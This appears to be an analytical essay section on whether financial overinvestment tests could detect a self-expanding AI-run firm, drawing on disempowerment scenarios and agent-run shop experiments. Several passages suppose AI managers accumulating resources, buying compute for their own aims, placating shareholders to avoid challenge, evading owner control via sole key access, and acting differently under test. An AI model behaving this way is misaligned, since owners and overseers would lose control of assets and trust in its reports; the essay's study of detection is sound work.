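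The test doesn't work on a single industry either. The five cloud companies absorbed $14 billion more than they generated in the first nine months of 2026, but any group of fast-growing firms with good projects would also absorb more than it generated, as long as the rest of the economy had savings to lend.

### American investment below what q implied

For most of this century, the more common worry about American firms was that they invested too little. In 2016, Gutiérrez and Philippon found that investment had drifted down while q drifted up, and they dated the start of the shortfall to the early 2000s. Under the earlier formula, a firm with a q of 1.5 should invest 15% of its capital a year, so if it invests 11%, its shortfall is 4% of its capital a year. The shortfall was larger in concentrated industries and at firms in which index funds and similar investors held large stakes, and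 these firms spent an unusually large share of their free cash flow on buybacks.

Investing less than average q suggests is close to the opposite of Jensen's overinvestment problem, but it doesn't prove that a firm missed profitable projects. A firm with market power serves its shareholders by holding investment below that level. Its customers pay more and get less than they would if rivals were investing too.

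The AI boom has not reversed this pattern across the economy. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from 2016 to 2025, found that the surge in technology companies' capital spending came from fewer than half a dozen firms. There is some sign of a broader response, though. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) found that capital spending grew faster at firms whose share prices track AI use more closely.

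Several of the few firms spending so much used to combine a high q with large buybacks. They may now be investing as q had long implied they should, because competition in AI has made it dangerous not to. If so, customers gain and the firms' high returns should shrink as capacity grows, even if managers waste no money. Returns had not shrunk by the third quarter of 2026, when operating margins were about 39% at Amazon's cloud business and 36% at Google's, but depreciation on the newest data centres had only begun to appear in the accounts.

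## What the tests would show for a self-expanding AI-run firm

People still decide how much the cloud companies spend on data centres, and nobody has yet identified a self-expanding AI-run firm. Any prediction of its test results has to rest on reasoning about how it would behave.

### Descriptions of firms that grow for themselves

*An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012) treats corporations as artificial creatures. It imagines one, perhaps in finance, with no workers or shareholders, and argues that corporations could plausibly work towards this if they value human work only for what it produces.

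Pueyo gives a more detailed reason why firms might stop paying people. His argument starts from the earnings that all firms together retain:

**Retained earnings = output − wages − dividends and interest paid to households − depreciation − taxes**

Pueyo argues that firms grow mainly out of retained earnings, so competition favours firms that keep the other items small. A firm could pay households nothing by having no real owners, like a nonprofit, or by belonging to another firm. Dividends between firms cancel out in the total because the money stays in the business sector. In Jensen's account, managers keep profits because they like running a large firm. Pueyo's argument doesn't require anyone to want growth, because firms that retain more would make up a rising share of the economy whatever their managers preferred. He is describing an extreme case, in which governments hardly interfere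 with markets and technology has almost no limits.

*TASRA* (2023), a classification of the risks that AI poses to whole societies, describes a scenario in which nearly every company either automates fully or fails. Automated companies prefer to deal with each other because they can trade faster, and they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. The web still sells cheap products to people, but the companies' own directors can't tell whether it serves humanity or merely appeases it.

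*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells this story with shareholders who revolt when their company's quarterly returns fall behind those of fully automated rivals. These shareholders expect a return, so a firm in the production web could pay generous dividends. The danger in the story comes from whom the firms trade with, which neither q nor the cash flow coefficient measures.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to let AI make investment decisions, because firms that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy, perhaps as shareholders, while most economic activity comes to serve AI operations such as computing facilities. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people struggle to afford necessities.

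*How to Count AIs* proposes a legal form, the "A-corp", for AI-run firms with human owners. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital key, and any AI system holding the full key could spend the firm's money and sign its contracts. The paper predicts that AI managers would guard these resources carefully, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power. That gives an AI manager a reason to retain profit even if it gains nothing from higher pay or status, the motives Jensen described.

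### Whether shareholders would keep control

Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that shareholders would keep control and collect the surplus. Most shareholders already know little about what happens inside their companies, yet they still receive the profits. If AI managers follow instructions, handing them more decisions could make shareholders richer. Shareholders wouldn't have to coordinate to protect their position, because each has a selfish reason to vote against giving it up.

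These critics also doubt that human ownership would slow a firm down. An owner could let the AI managers reinvest everything for thirty years and collect the money afterwards, and the firm would grow as fast as one without owners. Others argue that owners have to check what their managers do, and that firms with unchecked managers would pull ahead. The disagreement depends largely on whether owners could verify their managers' reliability once or would have to keep checking as the managers changed.

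The oil industry gives some reason to doubt the critics, because its shareholders had a legal claim on the profits in the early 1980s, but the companies kept spending the money on poor projects until takeover bidders appeared. AI managers might be easier to control than those executives, because an owner could replace them overnight without severance pay, but they might be harder to control if they held the only working key to the firm's bank account.

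*How to Count AIs* acknowledges that an A-corp's owner and its AI managers could want different things. An owner who disliked the managers' plans might take all the assets as dividends and close the firm. If the firm was doing well, the owner might instead let the managers spend some of its money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Both outcomes depend on the owner being able to get at the money. If the bank obeys only the key, the owner may need a court order, which helps only if the bank can carry it out.

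### What AI agents have done with a firm's money

A few experiments show how AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, handle a small business. The best known is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop set up by the startup Andon Labs. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna was told to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit.

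After four months, the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna told them not to worry. When one worker forgot her credit card and asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send the money through a payment service where it had no account.

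Another agent, which ran a vending machine at the AI company Anthropic, had made a similar mistake. Observer reports that Anthropic's staff talked it into steep discounts and that it lost money at first.

These agents wasted money on running costs, and none tried to build an empire. They resemble managers who want a quiet life, except that Luna created extra work for its staff by forgetting things. A Ukrainian article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, says that Luna applied for credit. That is normal for a new shop, but it shows that an agent may seek outside finance before its business has earned any money.

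Newer models have also lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs had three leading models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. The best-ranked model, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost an average of $89 per business, $65 of it on advertising, and sold nothing. If none of the businesses had good prospects, spending little was the right decision. But 77 hours is too short for most new businesses to find customers, so the ranking may simply have rewarded caution.

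The reports on these experiments don't describe any agent choosing between keeping a profit and paying it out, so they provide no direct evidence on retention. Humans also kept control throughout. Andon Labs signed the shop's lease, formally employs its staff and reviews Luna's messages. The rent for three years is $270,000, so unless the shop starts making money, it will survive only as long as the founders choose to pay for it.

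### Does competition favour firms that keep everything?

Pueyo's argument is strongest when one firm keeps all its profit and another pays some out. Suppose the first earns 8% a year on its capital and keeps all of it, so it grows by 8% a year. The second earns 15% and keeps half, so it grows by 7.5%. The first firm grows faster, although the second uses its capital much better.

| | Earns 8%, keeps everything | Earns 15%, keeps half |
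|---|---|---|
| Growth from its own profit | 8% | 7.5% |
| Capital after 50 years | 4,690 | 3,719 |
| Paid to shareholders over 50 years | 0 | 3,619 |
| Growth if it also borrows | 9.5% | 10% |

The first firm's advantage grows slowly. It is about a quarter larger after 50 years and twice as large after about 150. The second firm can close the gap at any time by keeping 54% of its profit instead of half.

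The result reverses when the firms raise outside money. In the last row of the table, each firm borrows half as much as its own capital at 5%. The first then earns 8% on 150, or 12, and has 9.5 left after interest of 2.5. The second earns 22.5 and has 20 left, of which it keeps 10. The second firm could instead match the first firm's growth by selling new shares worth 0.5 a year. At a 10% cost of capital, it is worth about 300, so those shares would be about a sixth of 1% of the company. The first firm would have trouble selling any shares if investors expected it never to pay them.

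The first firm is also more vulnerable in a price war. If falling prices take 8 percentage points off both firms' returns, the first earns nothing and stops growing. The second still earns 7% and can reinvest all of it by suspending its dividend. Paying a dividend slows a firm's growth in good times, but the firm can stop paying it in bad times, so the dividend is unlikely to drive a profitable firm out of business.

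Retaining all profits is a bigger advantage when the firms are equally productive. If both earn 10%, the firm that retains everything grows by 10% a year and the one that retains half grows by 5%, so after 50 years the first is about ten times as large. But if the second firm's shareholders used all their dividends to buy its new shares, it would also grow by 10%, apart from taxes and fees. If they reinvested only four-fifths of their dividends, it would grow by 9%, and the first firm would be about 58% larger after 50 years.

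The selection argument therefore depends on how much owners consume. Firms that support people would grow more slowly than equally productive firms that support nobody, by roughly the amount that people spend rather than reinvest. That could matter a lot over centuries, but the effect is much weaker than the one Pueyo describes, and a small difference in productivity would outweigh it. If AI-run firms did come to dominate an economy within a few decades, the more likely reason would be that they earned higher returns on their capital, and their human owners could share in those returns.

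No firm can earn 8% on new capital forever. If a firm started with 1% of the capital in a market growing 3% a year and reinvested all its earnings at 8%, it would own the whole market after 97 years. Its returns would fall long before then, as the oil companies' returns on exploration did, and its growth would slow as a result.

### The readings to expect

Since a self-expanding firm retains all its profit, its shares have value only because an owner, a bidder or a court might one day force it to pay out. Suppose the firm earns 8%, the cost of capital is 10%, and each year there is a chance p that someone gains control and makes it pay out all its profit from then on. After that, each dollar of capital would be worth 0.08/0.10, or 80 cents. Until then, the capital grows by 8% a year while investors discount at 10%, so

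**q = (1.08/1.10) × [0.8p + (1 − p)q]**

Solving for q gives these values:

| Yearly chance that someone forces a payout | q |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.28 |
| 2% | 0.42 |
| 5% | 0.58 |
| Payout has already begun | 0.80 |

A self-expanding firm that earns less than its cost of capital should therefore have a q below the strictest threshold, the tax-adjusted 0.75. The table also shows how much of q depends on control, since the firm's projects are the same in every row and only the chance of a payout differs. But a low q isn't enough to identify that chance, because a firm that earned 4.2% and paid out every dollar would also have a q of 0.42.

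The firm's payout would be zero throughout its records. That would also rule out the dividend tests, since the firm would never announce a dividend change.

If the firm spends each year's cash flow in the same year, its cash flow coefficient will be 1. But a well-run firm trying to grow as fast as possible would build up reserves in good years and spend them in bad ones, since stopping and restarting construction is expensive. Suppose its cash flow is 100, then 140, then 60, and it invests 100 each year. Its coefficient is zero, although it has put all 300 into expansion. The coefficient measures how much investment changes with cash flow from year to year, so a researcher should also add up several years' cash flow and compare it with everything the firm spent on plant, acquisitions and research over the same years.

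The fourth reading is that investment should not respond to valuation. When q falls, a firm that serves its shareholders invests less, while a self-expanding firm keeps investing as long as it has money. This difference would be very hard to see in one firm, because investment at ordinary low-q firms barely responds to q either.

A cash windfall might provide clearer evidence. The self-expanding firm would spend it on growth or save it for later growth, and pay none of it to shareholders. Some of the firms that won lawsuits raised their executives' pay or bought out shareholders who might have challenged the managers. An AI-run firm without human executives would have no executives to pay, but it might still buy out such shareholders. Its AI managers might also buy computing power for their own purposes, which could appear in the accounts as an ordinary business expense.

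### Firms that would look the same

Each of these readings is also common among firms that people run. The table gives what one would expect from each kind of firm:

| Kind of firm | q | Payout | Investment | After prospects worsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-expanding, poor returns | Low | None | All its cash, over several years | Continues while cash lasts |
| Empire-building managers | Low | Low | Follows cash | Continues while cash lasts |
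| State-controlled, expanding to create jobs | Low if returns are poor | Low | Follows cash | Continues if the state wants it |
| Investment boom | High | Falls | More than its cash | Drops |
| Self-expanding, high returns | High | None | All its cash or more | Not yet known |

The first two rows differ in payout and in how closely investment follows cash from year to year, but neither difference is reliable. A self-expanding firm that kept no reserves would also spend its cash as it came in. Empire builders usually pay something to keep shareholders quiet, but an AI manager might do the same, since a modest dividend could be the cheapest way to avoid a challenge and protect its other plans. A firm controlled by a local government, like many of the overinvesting Chinese companies, would also produce the same results if its owner wanted growth more than profit. The controlling owner approves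 of that spending, so the firm isn't escaping its owner's control, but its other shareholders lose money in the same way.

The last two rows are just as hard to distinguish. The cloud companies, for example, have a high q and are paying out a small share of their cash while they build. An outsider who saw only these figures couldn't tell whether people or AI systems had chosen to spend the money.

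### Firms the tests would miss

A self-expanding firm with high returns could pass every test for overinvestment. Suppose a firm earns 15% on its capital and investors expect it to keep everything for 20 years and then pay out all its profit. Each dollar of capital today grows to about $16 by then, and the firm's q is

**q = 1.5 × (1.15/1.10)²⁰ = 3.65**

If the firm paid out everything from the start, its q would be only 1.5. Investors would welcome the reinvestment and have no reason to worry until the firm missed the promised payout. For those 20 years of growth, it would look like a well-run company investing its profits, and it might well be one.

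A firm that pays its shareholders well may still do little for most people. An automated firm that sells only to other automated firms, employs nobody and pays half of its profit to ten shareholders could have a high q and a sensible payout policy. The tests measure whether a firm uses money well for its shareholders, so they can't detect the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people own valuable assets but have less and less influence over what the economy produces.

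The tests also cannot be applied to private companies such as Andon Labs, which have no share price, or to firms without shareholders, which Pueyo expects competition to favour. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility of AI systems that effectively own themselves. A researcher could measure the return on such a firm's capital if its accounts were public, but would have no market value to compare it with.

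The tests can also miss capital retained within a group of firms. Suppose a subsidiary earns 60 and pays all of it to its parent, which spends it on new subsidiaries. The subsidiary appears to pay out all its earnings, but households receive nothing. An analyst has to combine the accounts of the whole group to see this, which may be impossible if the parent's accounts are not public.

### Screening a thousand firms

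If self-expanding firms are rare, most of the firms flagged by even a fairly accurate test can be false positives. Suppose 5 firms out of 1,000 are self-expanding, and a combination of the tests flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the other firms. The tests would flag about 104 firms, of which only 4 would be self-expanding.

| | Firms | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Self-expanding | 5 | 4 |
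| All others | 995 | about 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 104 |

About 4% of the flagged firms (4 of 104) would be self-expanding. This estimate uses assumed rates, and the true error rate may be above 10% because many ordinary firms have low q, low payout or a high cash flow coefficient.

A second test could help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. With the same accuracy, it would again flag about 3 of the self-expanding firms and 10 of the others, so roughly a quarter of the firms flagged by both tests would be self-expanding. But tests for overinvestment tend to make the same errors. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 firms are empire builders, and each test flags 80% of them because they behave so much like self-expanding firms. If the first test still wrongly flags about 100 firms, 40 of them are empire builders. The second test would flag 32 of those 40 again, along with about 4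 of the ordinary firms, and only about 8% of the firms flagged by both tests would be self-expanding.

The tests' alarms would be correct more often if self-expanding firms became common. If 200 of the 1,000 firms were self-expanding, the first test alone would flag 160 of them and 80 others, so two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. But any response by then would come much later.

Averages across firms would be even less useful for finding the first few cases. Kim and colleagues' corrected cash flow coefficient for physical and intangible investment is 0.031. If 5 firms in 1,000 had a coefficient of 1 and the rest had 0.031, the simple average would rise to about 0.036, a change too small to notice.

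National accounts would show such firms only once they were a large part of the economy. If all firms kept all their profit, capital would grow at the rate it earned. By the earlier formula, total capital income would then equal investment, the borderline case in the test by Abel, Mankiw, Summers and Zeckhauser. Consumer spending's share of GDP, which Kulveit and colleagues put at about 70% in the United States, would also fall, but wars, recessions and ordinary investment booms can reduce it too.

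### Facts that would help

The most useful extra fact is whether anyone can force a payout. Shareholders in a listed company can vote out directors or sell to a bidder, and even in a weakly governed company they usually have some similar power. Suppose nobody can force a payout at any of the 5 self-expanding firms, and that the same is true of only 2% of the others. Keeping only the flagged firms where nobody has this power would cut the list from 104 to about 6, of which 4 would be self-expanding. The 2% may be too low, since takeover defences and controlling owners can leave outside shareholders with little power, but even at 10% only about 14 firms would remain to investigate.

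An investigator would need to know who can dismiss the AI managers, who can move money without their agreement, and whether anyone has done either. A dividend that the owners demanded and received is stronger evidence of control than an untested legal right. *How to Count AIs* would require every A-corp to have identifiable human owners and a public record of changes in ownership. This register would reveal firms that tried to operate without owners, but it wouldn't show whether a firm's owners could get the money out.

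The managers' instructions would also help. Luna was told to make a profit, and Andon Labs can read its messages to see what it did instead. Few outsiders see this much of a human executive's reasoning. But instructions are only a starting point, because Luna lost money despite having the right ones.

Researchers could also run an experiment that is impossible with human managers. They could give many copies of the same AI system control of a simulated firm each, with cash to spend but no good projects left, and count how many paid the money out. They could then vary the cash and the projects one at a time, without relying on rare windfalls. The result would be less reliable if the system behaved differently when it recognised a test, or if it had different tools and colleagues in the real firm.

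For profitable firms that the overinvestment tests miss, a better measure would be the share of a firm's income that reaches people. Pueyo's equation suggests how to calculate it. Take a firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms, and divide it by use:

| Use of 100 of value added | Ordinary firm | Self-expanding AI-run firm |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 2 |
| Dividends and interest paid to people | 15 | 0 |
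| Taxes | 8 | 8 |
| Replacing worn-out capital | 12 | 12 |
| Expansion | 5 | 78 |

At the first firm, 83 of every 100 go to people or governments, compared with 10 at the second. This measure doesn't need a share price, so it works for private firms and firms without shareholders, and a low result shows up even when q is high. It would still flag some ordinary firms, such as a young company that employs few people and is building its first plants. It also leaves out what customers gain from cheap products, which in *TASRA*'s story is the main thing people still get from the production web. An analyst would therefore also have to find out whether the firm's buyers are people or other automated firms.
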